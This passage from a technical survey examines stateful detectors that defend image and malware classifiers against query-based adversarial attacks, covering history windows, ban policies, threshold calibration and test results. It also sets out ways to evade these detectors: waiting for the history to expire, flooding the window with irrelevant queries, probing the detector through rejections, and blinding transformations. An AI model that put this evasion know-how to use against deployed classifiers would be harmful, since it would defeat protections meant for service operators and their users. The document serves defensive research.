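The window can be limited by time or by number of queries. Chen and colleagues calculated what it would take to evade each kind of limit, assuming an attacker who has a single account and knows in advance which queries would trigger a flag. With a limit of t hours, the attacker waits for the history to expire before each of these queries, so an attack with d detections takes about d × t hours. Their most effective attack had 97 detections, so a limit of 100 hours would stretch it to 9,700 hours, or about 13 months. With a limit of N queries, the attacker can push out the old queries by sending N irrelevant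 ones each time. If N is 10,000, the attack takes about 970,000 queries. At the price Google's image service charged at the time, these would have cost about $1,500, compared with $20 without the defence.

Limiting the number of stored queries weakens detection much more when users share a history, because other users' queries push out the attacker's without the attacker having to send extra ones. On a service that receives a million queries a day, a window of 10,000 queries covers about 14 minutes. At Facebook's 300 million images a day, it would cover less than three seconds.

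MalProtect kept a history of 10,000 queries in its tests. Rashid and Such leave open whether an attacker could evade it by spacing queries further apart than the window. They consider such an attack less practical, because the attacker would have to learn the window's size, spend time or money on spacing out the queries, and still fool the classifier. The attacker would still face the classifier on a busy service, but the wait between queries could be very short. A defender who uses a shared history should therefore set the window in hours or days and work out from the traffic how many queries it has to hold.

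Lee and colleagues group similar queries and, when storage is full, first delete the groups that have gone longest without a new match. The record of an attack therefore stays in storage while the attack continues, but an attacker who pauses for long enough can still get it deleted. To save space, Lee and colleagues store pieces of past queries in a Bloom filter, a compact table of bits that can falsely match an item it never stored but always matches one it holds. The defender can't delete single items from an ordinary Bloom filter, and so still has to replace the filter from time to time.

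### What to do with a flagged query

Chen and colleagues respond to a flagged query by banning the account, so every false positive locks out a legitimate customer because of one query. The ban also gives attackers some information about the detector. If it comes immediately, the attacker knows which query caused it. Chen and colleagues calculate that an attacker who chose queries to learn about the secret encoder as efficiently as possible could gain about 5.6 bits of information per account, using about 68 queries. They expect this would still take thousands of accounts.

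Delaying a ban reduces what the attacker can learn from its timing. If an account can send up to 2²⁰ queries (about a million) and the server bans it only when its query count reaches a power of two, the ban can happen at only 21 points, so its timing can reveal at most log₂ 21, or 4.4 bits. The drawback is that the attacker may get up to twice as many queries out of each account. Making each possible ban point 10% later than the last allows only 10% more queries, but the timing can then reveal up to 6.7 bits.

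Li and colleagues prefer to reject the flagged query and leave the account open. A false positive then denies a legitimate user one answer. An attacker can keep trying, so this response works only if the detector catches enough queries to deprive the search of the answers it needs. The attacker also learns immediately whether each query matched something in the history. The attacker who waits for resets depends on this information, as does OARS (Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling), an adaptive attack that, as Lee and colleagues describe it, probes the detector to find how much a query must change to avoid detection.

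A server could hide the detection by returning a false answer. Li and colleagues considered returning carefully biased results but rejected this because it takes more computation and record-keeping and might accidentally give the attacker correct information. The problem is simpler for malware, because the attacker needs the answer "benign". MalProtect returns "malware" for every flagged query, so a flagged query can never succeed, and the attacker can't easily tell whether the answer came from the detector or the classifier.

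The disguise is imperfect because the answer may switch from "benign" to "malware" when someone resends a legitimate program with a small change, which suggests that something other than the classifier is responding. False positives are also worse than with a refusal, because the user receives a wrong verdict with no sign that it might be wrong. The method also needs one answer that is always useless to the attacker. An image classifier with a thousand classes has no such label, since any class might be the target of a targeted attack. Rashid and Such leave the comparison of different responses to future work.

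### Running time and storage

Li and colleagues' server took 23 minutes to compare one ImageNet query with a million stored images, so it could check about 63 queries a day. With a history of a million CIFAR-10 queries, which are smaller, PRADA took 3.4 seconds per query, Chen and colleagues' detector took 12 seconds, and Blacklight took 4 to 8 milliseconds.

Blacklight's running time stayed almost flat as the history grew to a million queries, because it looks up only the stored queries that share a hash with the new one. Calculating the hashes took 99% of the time, and moving this work to a GPU reduced the total to 0.4 milliseconds for CIFAR-10 and 20 milliseconds for ImageNet.

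A major platform that receives 300 million images a day must check about 3,500 per second. If each machine handles one query at a time and the history holds a million queries, a 12-second check would need more than 40,000 machines, while an 8-millisecond check would need 28. A full day's history would be 300 times longer. At 1.6 kilobytes per fingerprint, Blacklight would need about 480 gigabytes to hold it, which is expensive but feasible.

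Malware detectors have so far used much shorter histories. Rashid and Such tested detectors with 10,000 stored vectors and measured worst-case times of 0.03 to 0.6 seconds for the L0 detector, PRADA and the method of Chen and colleagues, and 0.4 to 0.6 seconds for MalProtect. These times grow in proportion to the length of the history, so a million stored vectors would take 100 times as long.

Rashid and Such's storage figure is harder to accept. They report that 10,000 queries take up about 0.08 megabytes, or 8 bytes per query. The figure is the same for all three of their datasets, even though the vectors have 10,000, 22,761 and 58,975 features. At one bit per feature, 10,000 vectors would take up 12.5, 28 and 74 megabytes. Storing only the positions of the present features would save space, but 8 bytes can hold only four 16-bit positions. Eight bytes is the usual size of a memory pointer,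 so they may have measured references to the vectors instead of the vectors themselves.

The error, if it is one, does not change the practical conclusion, because even 74 megabytes is very little for a server. Packing the features into bits would also speed up the comparison. A processor can compare 64 binary features at once, so an exact L0 search through 10,000 vectors of 10,000 features takes about 1.6 million steps, or a few milliseconds. Searching a million vectors would take a fraction of a second and 1.25 gigabytes of memory. Binary malware features therefore don't need an approximate method like Blacklight's until the history becomes very large.

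## Setting the threshold

A higher threshold τ catches attack queries that are further apart, but it also flags more legitimate queries. Designers have based τ on measured distances between legitimate inputs, on a mathematical model of the matching process, or on their own judgement.

### Percentiles of legitimate distances

The most direct method is to measure how close legitimate inputs come to one another and set τ at a low percentile of those distances. Chen and colleagues chose τ so that their detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set if someone sent all of it in random order. Their score for an image is its mean distance to its 50 nearest neighbours. The defender calculates this score for every training image, sorts the scores, and places τ just above the lowest 0.1%, which is 50 of the 50,000 images.

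This method works with any distance. It gives a threshold of 5.07 for raw L2 and a separate one for the encoder, whose distances are on a different scale. Both versions have the same false positive rate, so their detection results are directly comparable.

The 0.1% false positive rate is a choice. Chen and colleagues point out that some research on detecting adversarial examples accepts about 5%, but that a real service may need less than 0.1%. At 0.1%, a customer who sent as many images as the training set contains, and of a similar kind, would trigger about 50 flags, and the first would get the account closed. Most customers send far fewer images, and each image is also less likely to be flagged when the customer's history is shorter.

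Because the threshold rests on 50 images, random variation of about seven images either way would put the true rate between roughly 0.09% and 0.11%. The choice of data is a bigger concern, because Chen and colleagues trained the encoder on the same images, and part of that training pushed different images apart. New images may lie closer together, which would raise the real false positive rate above 0.1%. Setting the threshold on images that were not used to train the encoder avoids this problem.

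### Modelling the matching process

For Blacklight, which requires more than T shared hashes, the choice of T can draw on the matching bound that Li and colleagues derived. With N = 3,053 windows in a CIFAR-10 image, S = 50 hashes in a fingerprint and T = 25, the probability of flagging two images that differ in D windows is at most

Σ C(3,053 − D, k) · C(D, 50 − k) / C(3,053, 50), summed over k from 26 to 50

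The numerator counts the ways to draw k unchanged windows and 50 − k changed ones, and the denominator counts all possible draws of 50. This is the hypergeometric distribution, which also gives the chance of getting at least 26 red balls in 50 draws from an urn without replacement.

The formula gives an upper bound because it accounts for only one of the two fingerprints. A hash counts as a match only if it is among the 50 largest in both images. If one fingerprint contains 28 hashes from unchanged windows and the other contains 24, only 24 match. Li and colleagues found that the bound was close to measured results on CIFAR-10.

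The formula gives these maximum probabilities for three values of T:

| Share of windows unchanged | T = 15 | T = 25 | T = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 30% | 43% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
| 40% | 91% | 6% | under 0.01% |
| 50% | over 99% | 44% | under 0.01% |
| 60% | over 99% | 90% | 0.1% |
| 70% | over 99% | over 99% | 4% |
| 80% | over 99% | over 99% | 44% |
| 90% | over 99% | over 99% | 98% |

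The probability of a flag rises steeply around the point where the share of unchanged windows equals T/S. A smaller fingerprint would make the rise more gradual. With 10 hashes and a T of 5, two images that share 20% of their windows would have a 0.6% chance of a flag, compared with about 4 in 10 million for 50 hashes and a T of 25. This is consistent with the finding by Li and colleagues that fingerprints of fewer than about 20 hashes noticeably increase false positives.

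Even with the model, the defender needs data on how many windows legitimate images share. Li and colleagues suggest measuring this on the classifier's training data and then choosing T for the desired false positive rate. The average over all pairs is not very informative, because false positives come from the most similar pairs, such as two unrelated photographs that both contain a large area of plain white. The model also assumes that the windows within an image all have different hashes, which is not true of such areas.

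The bound also applies to a single pair, whereas the detector compares each query with the whole history. If a legitimate query shared 20% of its windows with each of a million stored images, a probability of 4 in 10 million per pair could make its overall chance of a false flag as high as one in three. If it shared only 10%, the probability per pair would be below one in 10 trillion, and the overall chance would stay small even with 300 million stored images.

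Li and colleagues chose T = 25, half the fingerprint, for all four of their image tasks and measured a false positive rate below 0.1% on each. On CIFAR-10, lowering T to 15 improved detection of attacks with larger perturbation budgets but raised the false positive rate from 0.0% to 0.74%.

### Choosing a constant by hand

Some thresholds are round numbers, such as the L0 threshold of 10 that Rashid and Such use for malware. A constant threshold needs no calibration data and is easy to interpret on binary vectors, but it doesn't account for input size, history length or how much legitimate inputs vary.

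The meaning of a raw L2 threshold depends on input size. An L2 distance of 5.07 between two CIFAR-10 images corresponds to a typical difference of 0.09 per value. The same typical difference between two 224 × 224 ImageNet images gives an L2 distance of about 35. A defender who kept the threshold of 5.07 for the larger images would therefore be using a much stricter definition of similarity. Normalised L2 solves this problem, but the defender would still have to measure the false positive rate.

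### How the history changes the threshold

The chance of a false match with at least one of n stored queries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance for a single pair. To keep the false positive rate at r, the defender therefore needs

p = 1 − (1 − r)^(1/n) ≈ r / n

For r = 0.1% and n = 10,000, p has to be about one in 10 million. The table shows the p needed for other history sizes, and what happens if the defender sets τ for 10,000 queries and then changes the size of the history:

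| Stored queries | p needed for a 0.1% rate | Rate with τ set for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 9.5% |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 63% |

The more varied the legitimate inputs are, the less τ has to fall to accommodate a longer history. Suppose the inputs vary smoothly in m independent ways, so that p is proportional to τᵐ at short distances. If the history becomes 100 times longer, τ has to fall by only about 21% when m = 20, because 100^(−1/20) is 0.79, but by 78% when m = 3.

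Such small probabilities are hard to measure in a small sample. Ten thousand inputs form about 50 million pairs, of which only five would be close if p were one in 10 million. If p were one in a billion, the defender would need 100,000 inputs and 5 billion comparisons to find five close pairs. The defender can more simply fill a history to its working size, send legitimate queries through the detector and count the flags.

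False positives should be counted only once the history is full. With periodic resets, the false positive rate starts near zero and rises as queries accumulate, so the average over a cycle is about half the rate at the end. Blacklight's rate on ImageNet was below 0.1% in the tests that supported T = 25, with a test set of 50,000 images. It was 0.37% with the longer history that built up when Li and colleagues turned off resets and sent a million images.

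### Near-duplicates in legitimate traffic

The formula's assumption of independence fails when users send several photographs of one object, edited copies of a picture, or successive frames of a video. Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on two collections of such images.

The first dataset contained 80,000 Flickr photographs for each of 20 ImageNet labels, such as "daisy" and "toaster". The false positive rate averaged 0.37% but ranged from 0.03% for "fly" to 1.01% for "snail". Every label had about the same number of images, so the length of the history can't explain this difference.

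The second collection consisted of frames from YouTube videos of celebrities' faces. Li and colleagues extracted 587,137 frames and removed 33,227 exact duplicates. Blacklight flagged 1.74% of the rest.

In the test with a million ImageNet images, the history held half a million images on average, so a rate of 0.37% implies a p of roughly 7 in a billion. With that p, and assuming independence, the formula predicts rates of about 0.03% for each Flickr label and 0.2% for the video frames. The measured rates were about 12 and 8 times higher, respectively.

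A better approximation treats near-duplicates separately. If a share c of legitimate queries have a near-duplicate in the history, and the others match only by chance, the false positive rate is

c + (1 − c) · [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

A shorter history reduces the second part but may leave c almost unchanged, because a video frame usually resembles the frame just before it. Reducing τ lowers c only if the legitimate near-duplicates are further apart than the new threshold. If they are as close together as the attacker's queries, no threshold can separate them from the attack.

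The surveillance stills that Lee and colleagues mention may be a harder case than the YouTube clips. They are likely to share more windows than clips from a moving camera, because a fixed camera records the same background in every frame.

Removing exact duplicates also greatly lowers the measured rate. If Blacklight had flagged the 33,227 identical frames as well, it would have flagged 7.3% of all frames. The published rate therefore applies only to a service that handles exact repeats separately.

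### What a threshold can guarantee

Suppose every query in an attack lies within ε of the source. By the triangle inequality, no two queries are more than 2ε apart. A detector that flags any query less than τ from its closest earlier query would therefore flag every query after the first if τ were above 2ε.

A lower threshold gives a much weaker guarantee. In L2, each of the d axes through the source has two points at distance ε from the source, one in each direction. Points on the same axis are 2ε apart and any other two are √2·ε (about 1.41ε) apart, so all 2d points are at least √2·ε from one another. For a CIFAR-10 image, 6,144 queries could therefore lie within the budget without triggering a threshold of √2·ε or less. The axes can be any set of perpendicular directions, so a point need not correspond to a large change in a single pixel value.

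The number of unflagged queries falls sharply once τ is above √2·ε. For M points within ε of the source, the squared distances between all pairs add up to at most M²ε². There are M(M − 1)/2 pairs, and if the detector flags none of the points, each squared distance is at least τ². It follows that

M ≤ τ² / (τ² − 2ε²)

A threshold of τ = 1.5ε allows at most nine unflagged queries in a ball of radius ε, however many dimensions the input has. When τ is smaller than ε, the number can grow exponentially with the input dimension d. The ball then has room for at least (ε/τ)ᵈ points that are τ or more apart, which is 2ᵈ when τ is half of ε.

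Other distances have no such turning point at √2·ε. Under L∞, the region within ε of the source is a cube whose 2ᵈ corners are all 2ε apart, so an attacker can send 2ᵈ queries without being flagged at any threshold up to 2ε. Under L0, if each query changes a separate set of b features, any two queries differ in 2b features. With 10,000 binary features and b = 5, an attacker can send 2,000 such queries, all 10 apart, and a detector that flags distances below 10 would miss them all.

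A threshold above √2·ε may produce too many false positives. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the L∞ budget of 0.05 keeps the final image within an L2 distance of 2.77 from the source, so √2·ε is 3.92 and 2ε is 5.54. Their threshold of 5.07 lies between the two, but it applies to the average distance to 50 neighbours. An image's closest neighbour is never further away than that average, so a closest-match rule with a threshold of 5.54 would flag at least the 0.1% of training images that theirs flags, and probably many more.

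Even a threshold above 2ε guarantees detection only for queries within the perturbation budget, and attackers can send queries outside it. In practice, detection depends on the attacker needing closely spaced queries to make progress. When Chen and colleagues made the Boundary Attack's steps large enough to avoid detection by the encoder, the attack no longer converged. This is some evidence that attackers need closely spaced queries, but it covers only one search method. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a future attack that doesn't need similar queries would evade Blacklight.

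### A formal trade-off

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derive upper bounds on how well a detector can perform at a given false positive rate. They consider an attacker who estimates a gradient by adding random noise δ to a legitimate image x. Each value of δ follows a normal distribution with standard deviation β. Their detection rate is the probability that the detector flags x + δ after storing x. This rate is therefore closer to detection coverage than to the attack detection rate, which counts whole attacks.

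They begin with a toy detector that rounds every value to the nearest whole number and flags a query if the result is identical to a stored one. Legitimate images come from separate normal distributions, each centred on a different point with whole-number coordinates. If r is the false positive rate and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, their bound is

detection rate ≤ 1 − [2 − 2Φ(0.5/β)]ᵈ · (1 − r)

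The expression in square brackets is the probability that the noise moves one value by more than 0.5, and raising it to the power d gives the probability that it moves all d values that far. But from the centre of a rounding cell, a single such move is enough to change the result. The published bound is valid but very loose, because the probability that all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-sized image move that far is practically zero. Using the probability that at least one value does gives a tighter bound:

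detection rate ≤ 1 − [1 − (2Φ(0.5/β) − 1)ᵈ] · (1 − r)

With d = 3,072 and r = 0.1%, this is 99.8% for β = 0.1, 82% for β = 0.125 and 7% for β = 0.15. A small increase in the noise can therefore make a rounding detector nearly useless. The toy model is less useful for choosing a threshold because it doesn't have one. In this model, r changes only with the spread of the legitimate images around their centres.

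The general version does have a threshold. The detector converts each image into features H(x) and flags two images if their features are within τ of each other. Hooda and colleagues assume that the distance between features is always at least K_L times and at most K_U times the distance between the images. They also define r as the probability that two random legitimate images match. If A is the average distance between two such images, the result is equivalent to

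detection rate ≤ P( ‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U / K_L) · A / (1 − r) )

A legitimate pair always matches if the images are within τ/K_U of each other. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its average, a false positive rate of r then requires τ to be at most K_U · A / (1 − r). The attack query can be flagged only if its noise is no longer than τ/K_L. Substituting the largest allowed τ gives the bound.

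As expected, the bound on detection falls with a lower r or a larger β and rises when legitimate images are further apart. But the bound is too loose to use for setting a threshold. Even if K_U equals K_L, it excludes only thresholds above roughly the average distance between unrelated images. On a CIFAR-sized image, noise with β = 0.01 has a length of about 0.55, far below that average, so the bound is practically 100%.

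The rate r applies to a single pair, not a whole history. If each pair had a 0.1% chance of matching, a query compared with 10,000 independent stored images would almost certainly trigger a flag. A defender therefore has to convert r with the history formula before applying this result to a real service.

Hooda and colleagues tested the trade-off on Blacklight and on PIHA, a detector that compares hashes based on the pattern of colours in an image. They used random samples of a million images from ImageNet and from TinyImages, the larger collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. They varied the threshold and estimated the detection rate from noisy copies of 100 images. In every case, a higher detection rate came with more false positives, as did keeping the same rate on noisier copies. On ImageNet, both detectors did worse once β rose above 0.01. These measurements are more useful to a defender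 than the bounds because they show how real detectors perform across the whole range of thresholds.

The experiments provide weaker support for the role of K_U/K_L. Hooda and colleagues compared feature distances with image distances for 10,000 pairs and found a wider range of ratios for PIHA than for Blacklight. They take PIHA's higher detection rates as confirmation. But a larger K_U/K_L only raises the upper bound, and a detector can perform far below it. Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't cover either detector, because two different images can have identical hashes, in which case K_L is zero and the theorem gives no bound.

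They also examined whether the attacker can simply use more noise. In their experiments, following gradients estimated with a larger β increased the classifier's error by less. They offer a theorem in support, but it can't be correct as printed. It compares the length of the true gradient with the length of an estimate from k noisy directions. The estimate is typically about β√k times as long as the true gradient. With β = 0.01 and k = 100, that is about a tenth, yet the theorem implies that the two lengths are almost certainly nearly equal. The experimental result doesn't depend on the theorem, and it is consistent with NES losing accuracy when it samples from a wider area.

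### A calibration procedure

Because the available bounds are too loose to set τ, the defender has to measure it on legitimate traffic. The following procedure combines percentile calibration with the corrections for history size and near-duplicates:

1. **Collect legitimate queries in the order they arrived.** Recent traffic from the service itself is best, with known attacks removed and a limit on how much any one account contributes. Otherwise, an attacker could send many near-duplicates during calibration and push τ down. A new service can begin with public data, but not with the images that trained its encoder.
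2. **Keep the near-duplicates.** Remove exact repeats only if the live server will handle them separately. If the sample lacks video frames, resized pictures or new versions of the same file, add them in the proportions expected in real use. For example, if 10% of queries were video frames with a false positive rate of 1.74% and the rest had a rate of 0.37%, the overall rate would be about 0.51%.
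3. **Fill the history to its working size.** Use the same reset or sliding window as the live detector, and keep one history per account or one for everyone, as the live service will. Shuffling the queries would separate near-duplicates that normally arrive together, and a sliding window might then miss them.
4. **Record the score of each further query and choose the percentile.** With 100,000 scores and a target of 0.1%, τ goes just above the 100th smallest. If all the scores were independent, random variation would be about 10 queries either way. Near-duplicates make it larger, so the defender should repeat the calculation on different days or groups of users.
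5. **Test τ on later traffic.** Report the rate for each type of input as well as the average. The Flickr average of 0.37% concealed a rate of 1.01% for one label, and a customer who sends mostly that kind of picture would experience the higher rate.
6. **Compare τ with the distances that attacks produce.** If attack queries are usually further apart than τ, raising it will exceed the target for false positives. The defender then needs a different distance, a shorter history or an additional signal.

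The defender should recalibrate τ after any change to the distance, the encoder, the input size or the length of the history. The defender should also recalibrate when the traffic changes, for example when a new customer uploads video or when higher volume puts more queries into a history limited by time. Tracking the daily share of flagged queries helps reveal such changes, but a sudden rise can also mean an attack is under way. The defender should therefore inspect a sample of the flagged queries before lowering τ, because a lower threshold would let more of an attack through.

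## Testing the check on image attacks

Because τ is set on legitimate traffic, the defender has to test the check on attacks to learn how many it detects and whether it stops them. Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on four image tasks with eight attacks in the final version of their paper, published in 2022. Blacklight detected every attack, and none succeeded. An earlier version of the paper, which still circulates, covers only five attacks. Other groups have since obtained weaker results with some of the same attacks, and attacks that adapt to the detector usually evade it.

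### Blacklight against eight attacks

The four tasks were MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and GTSRB, a set of small photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. For each attack, Li and colleagues drew 1,000 source images from the test set (500 for ImageNet) and picked a random wrong class as the target. An attack ran until it succeeded or reached 100,000 queries. The perturbation budget was 0.05 in L∞ or normalised L2, depending on the attack, except for L∞ attacks on MNIST, which needed 0.1 to succeed.

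The eight attacks include both versions of NES, the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and ECO. Two others, QEBA and the Policy-Driven Attack, are variants of HopSkipJump. QEBA estimates only part of the gradient, and the Policy-Driven Attack uses a neural network to choose its directions. SurFree doesn't estimate a gradient at all and relies on the geometry of the decision boundary. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the four tasks:

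| Attack | Detection coverage | Average queries to first flag | Success without Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES with scores | 98.3–99.5% | 2 | 45–100% |
| NES with labels only | 98.0–99.0% | 2–3 | 1–89% |
| ECO | 99.4–100% | 2 | 43–93% |
| HopSkipJump | 97.1–98.7% | 5–7 | 59–100% |
| QEBA | 96.9–99.5% | 6–8 | 92–100% |
| SurFree | 96.8–98.3% | 7–8 | 84–100% |
| Policy-Driven Attack | 97.3–99.1% | 5–8 | 74–100% |
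| Boundary Attack | 64.2–95.1% | 18–42 | 21–95% |

The attack detection rate was 100% in every row. When the server refused the flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

A success rate of 0% against Blacklight is stronger evidence when the attack usually works without a defence. Label-only NES succeeded in only 1% of undefended runs on MNIST, so Blacklight had almost nothing to prevent. The undefended success rate was below half in 7 of the 32 combinations of attack and task. The results for HopSkipJump, QEBA, SurFree and the Policy-Driven Attack on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are better evidence, because these attacks succeeded in 99% to 100% of runs without Blacklight.

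Refusing queries worked because coverage was high. HopSkipJump needed an average of 1,205 queries on CIFAR-10, and at a coverage of 97.1%, the server would answer only about 35 of them. In the same tests, Chen and colleagues' detector and PRADA had a coverage of 0.8% to 2.1% and stopped no attacks, mainly because they keep a separate history for each account. The comparison is therefore little evidence of which distance is best.

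Li and colleagues also tried Sparse-RS, which searches for a universal patch, a small pattern that makes the classifier fail on many images. Coverage was 97.6% to 98.9%, and again no attack succeeded. Without Blacklight, 11% to 55% of attacks succeeded. A patch leaves most of the picture unchanged, which helps a detector that counts matching windows.

### Why Blacklight catches the Boundary Attack later

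The Boundary Attack's queries start far apart and get closer together only as the search nears the source. HopSkipJump also starts far from the source, but it produces near-duplicate queries in its first round.

Li and colleagues tested this explanation by running the Boundary Attack for up to a million queries. If the near-duplicates come late, a longer run should contain a larger share of them. Coverage rose from about 64% to between 70% and 76% on the three tasks with small images, and from 95% to 97% on ImageNet. No attack succeeded in the longer runs either.

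Undefended attacks took longer on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, which could explain the higher coverage on ImageNet, but they took longest on MNIST, where coverage was only 64%. The query counts for the longer runs are also puzzling. On CIFAR-10, 95% of undefended attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries, after an average of 6,082. With the higher limit, 96% succeeded, but the reported average is 829,124, so the two averages can't both describe successful runs of the same attack.

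At 64% coverage, the attacker would still get answers to about 36,000 of 100,000 queries, six times as many as the attack normally needs on CIFAR-10. The attack probably fails anyway because most of the answers are to widely spaced queries, and the server refuses the close ones that the attacker needs to finish.

### Repeating the tests

Two later papers compared their own detectors with Blacklight. In *AdvQDet*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran seven attacks on five datasets. Blacklight stopped every attack on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs. But on the three datasets with larger images, the Boundary Attack succeeded in 4% of runs on ImageNet, 3% on pet photographs and 15% on flower photographs. The first flag came after an average of 238 to 297 queries on these datasets, compared with 42 on ImageNet in the original test.

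Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Query Provenance Analysis*, measured coverage. They used the published default settings and 100 source images per dataset. Their results agree with the original ones for some attacks and contradict them for others:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 2022 | CIFAR-10, 2024 | ImageNet, 2022 | ImageNet, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES with scores | 98.3% | 97% | 99.4% | 98% |
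| HopSkipJump | 97.1% | 95% | 98.7% | 95% |
| QEBA | 96.9% | 95% | 98.3% | 94% |
| Boundary Attack | 64.4% | 21% | 95.1% | 3% |
| SurFree | 96.8% | 7% | 97.6% | 5% |

One likely reason is that Li, Zhang and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack and SurFree as untargeted attacks, while the 2022 test assigned every attack a target class. An untargeted attack is usually easier. On CIFAR-10, SurFree needed an average of 167 queries in their test and 1,396 in the 2022 test, so it may have finished in theirs before its queries became very similar.

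Li, Zhang and colleagues also tested the Square Attack, a score-based attack that changes random square areas of the image. It was also untargeted and needed only 346 queries on ImageNet, yet Blacklight flagged 98% of those queries. A short search alone therefore doesn't explain low coverage, and how an attack moves through the input space seems to matter more than how long it runs.

Both groups had an interest in showing that existing detectors were weak. But a badly configured copy of Blacklight would probably have done worse on every attack, and this copy did nearly as well as the original on NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA.

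The later results also show that a defense can flag an attack early and still miss most of its queries. On CIFAR-10, Blacklight first flagged the Boundary Attack after an average of 2.5 queries but flagged only 21% of the attack's queries. This would look like a complete success in a test that reported only the attack detection rate or the time to the first flag.

### Larger perturbation budgets

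In the original tests, all attacks had to end close to the source. Li and colleagues also measured what happens when the attacker may change the image more. They ran five attacks on CIFAR-10 with budgets of up to 0.2, using 20 runs for each setting. NES and ECO gained nothing, and Blacklight detected all their runs. The other two attacks began to escape at a normalised L2 budget of 0.15. The table gives their attack detection rates with the default threshold of T = 25 matching hashes and with T = 15:

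| Normalised L2 budget | HopSkipJump, T = 25 | HopSkipJump, T = 15 | Boundary, T = 25 | Boundary, T = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 55% | 80% | 75% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 95% |

Lowering T helped a great deal against the Boundary Attack. Against HopSkipJump, it helped at a budget of 0.15 but not at 0.20. It also raised the false positive rate to 0.74%. The detection rates are rough. For example, 55% means 11 runs out of 20, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between a third and three quarters. HopSkipJump showed a similar pattern on the other tasks, where Blacklight with T = 15 detected 70% to 90% of the attack's runs at 0.15 and 40% to 85% at 0.20.

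Only these two attacks benefit from a larger budget, probably because of where they start. Both begin at an image with the wrong label, move towards the source, and can stop once they are within the budget. A larger budget lets them stop earlier, after fewer close queries. Label-only NES also starts far from the source, but it samples so densely around each point that it produces near-duplicates from the beginning.

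A normalised L2 distance of 0.15 corresponds to a typical change of 38 steps on the 255-step scale, which is easy to see. Li and colleagues point out that such budgets exceed the distance between some pairs of unrelated images. A visible change would reveal the attack if a person checked the images, but an automatic filter may process millions of images that nobody looks at.

### Transformed queries

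Chen and colleagues found that query blinding, which randomly alters each query to hide its similarity to the others, often made the attack fail. They ran NES with eight kinds of alteration, each moving an image by an average of 2.32 in L2. The attack succeeded most often with brightness changes, at 55%, compared with 27% for changes to the scale of the pixel values, 23% for contrast, 7% each for rotation and cropping, 4% for shifting, and 0% for Gaussian noise. Successful attacks still triggered an average of 119 to 308 flags, depending on the alteration.

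The auto-encoder was the most effective form of blinding, and NES succeeded in 76% of runs with it. The attack triggered 97 flags, compared with 6,377 for the unmodified version, mainly because it took fewer samples at each point and so finished sooner.

Blinding did little to help the Boundary Attack. Random brightness changes reduced its success rate from 100% to 2%. The attack sets its step size based on the answers to its recent queries, and altering those queries made it shrink its steps too soon, so it stalled before reaching the source image. With auto-encoder blinding, the attack succeeded in 61% of runs and triggered 240 flags, only slightly fewer than the 288 without blinding.

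Li and colleagues ran similar tests on Blacklight, with random noise and with shifts, rotations and zooms. Even without a detector, HopSkipJump succeeded in at most 15% of runs under the geometric changes, and ECO in none. The Boundary Attack still succeeded in 90% of runs, and score-based NES in 60% to 100%. Blacklight detected every attack that would have succeeded without it.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the published figures for these tests are attack detection rates, which count an attack as detected if even one query is flagged. In a search of thousands of queries, two are likely to receive almost the same random alteration. For example, a shift of up to 10% moves a CIFAR-10 image by at most three whole pixels in each direction. An attacker who used only whole-pixel shifts would have 7 × 7 = 49 to choose from, and would use each one about 245 times in an attack of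 12,000 queries. The coverage determines whether refusing the flagged queries would also have stopped the attack.

Li and colleagues also made the attack's steps larger. Increasing the step size of NES more than a thousandfold reduced its success rate to 0%. For HopSkipJump, they increased it up to a millionfold, and the success rate fell to 15%. Blacklight still detected every run. Li, Zhang and colleagues draw the same general conclusion about blinding, that it can evade the detector but makes the attack less effective. They attribute this to the attacker choosing the alterations without using anything learned about the detector.

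### Fewer queries

An attack that needs fewer queries gives the detector fewer chances to find a match. An attacker can save queries by starting from an adversarial example computed on a substitute model and using the target model's outputs only to improve it. Li and colleagues tested two of these hybrid attacks on CIFAR-10. The attacks needed 1,240 and 1,473 queries on average, but Blacklight's coverage was still about 99%, because the improvement phase produces near-duplicate queries, as any other search does.

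Chen and colleagues tried a different hybrid. Their attacker sends widely spaced queries around the source image, trains a small substitute model on the responses, and uses that model to compute the adversarial example. The attack triggered 82 flags in 8,192 queries, the fewest of any attack they tested. But it succeeded in only 14% of runs, and only as an untargeted attack.

To test Blacklight against future attacks that might need fewer queries, Li and colleagues took recorded attacks on CIFAR-10 and kept only a few evenly spaced queries from each. With 50 queries left, Blacklight still detected every run of four attacks and 89% of Boundary Attack runs. With 10 left, it detected 100% of runs for ECO, 95% for NES with scores, 91% for HopSkipJump, 48% for the Boundary Attack and 31% for label-only NES. These shortened records only roughly approximate a real attack, because their queries are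 spread along the path of a long search, and an attacker limited to 10 queries would choose them differently.

Blacklight was also tested against a hypothetical attacker who could learn the exact gradient from a single query. The test simulated this with two standard attacks that use the model's weights, counting each gradient step as one query. The CW attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, needed 6.3 queries on average, and Blacklight detected every run. Projected gradient descent needed 3.1, and Blacklight detected 81% of runs. No real query-based attack learns this much from one query, so the result is close to a worst case for the detector.

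Some attacks now need very few queries. Wang and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 with no defense, the Square Attack took an average of 17 queries and SurFree took 77. Blacklight still prevented both from succeeding in their tests.

### Step sizes adapted to the detector

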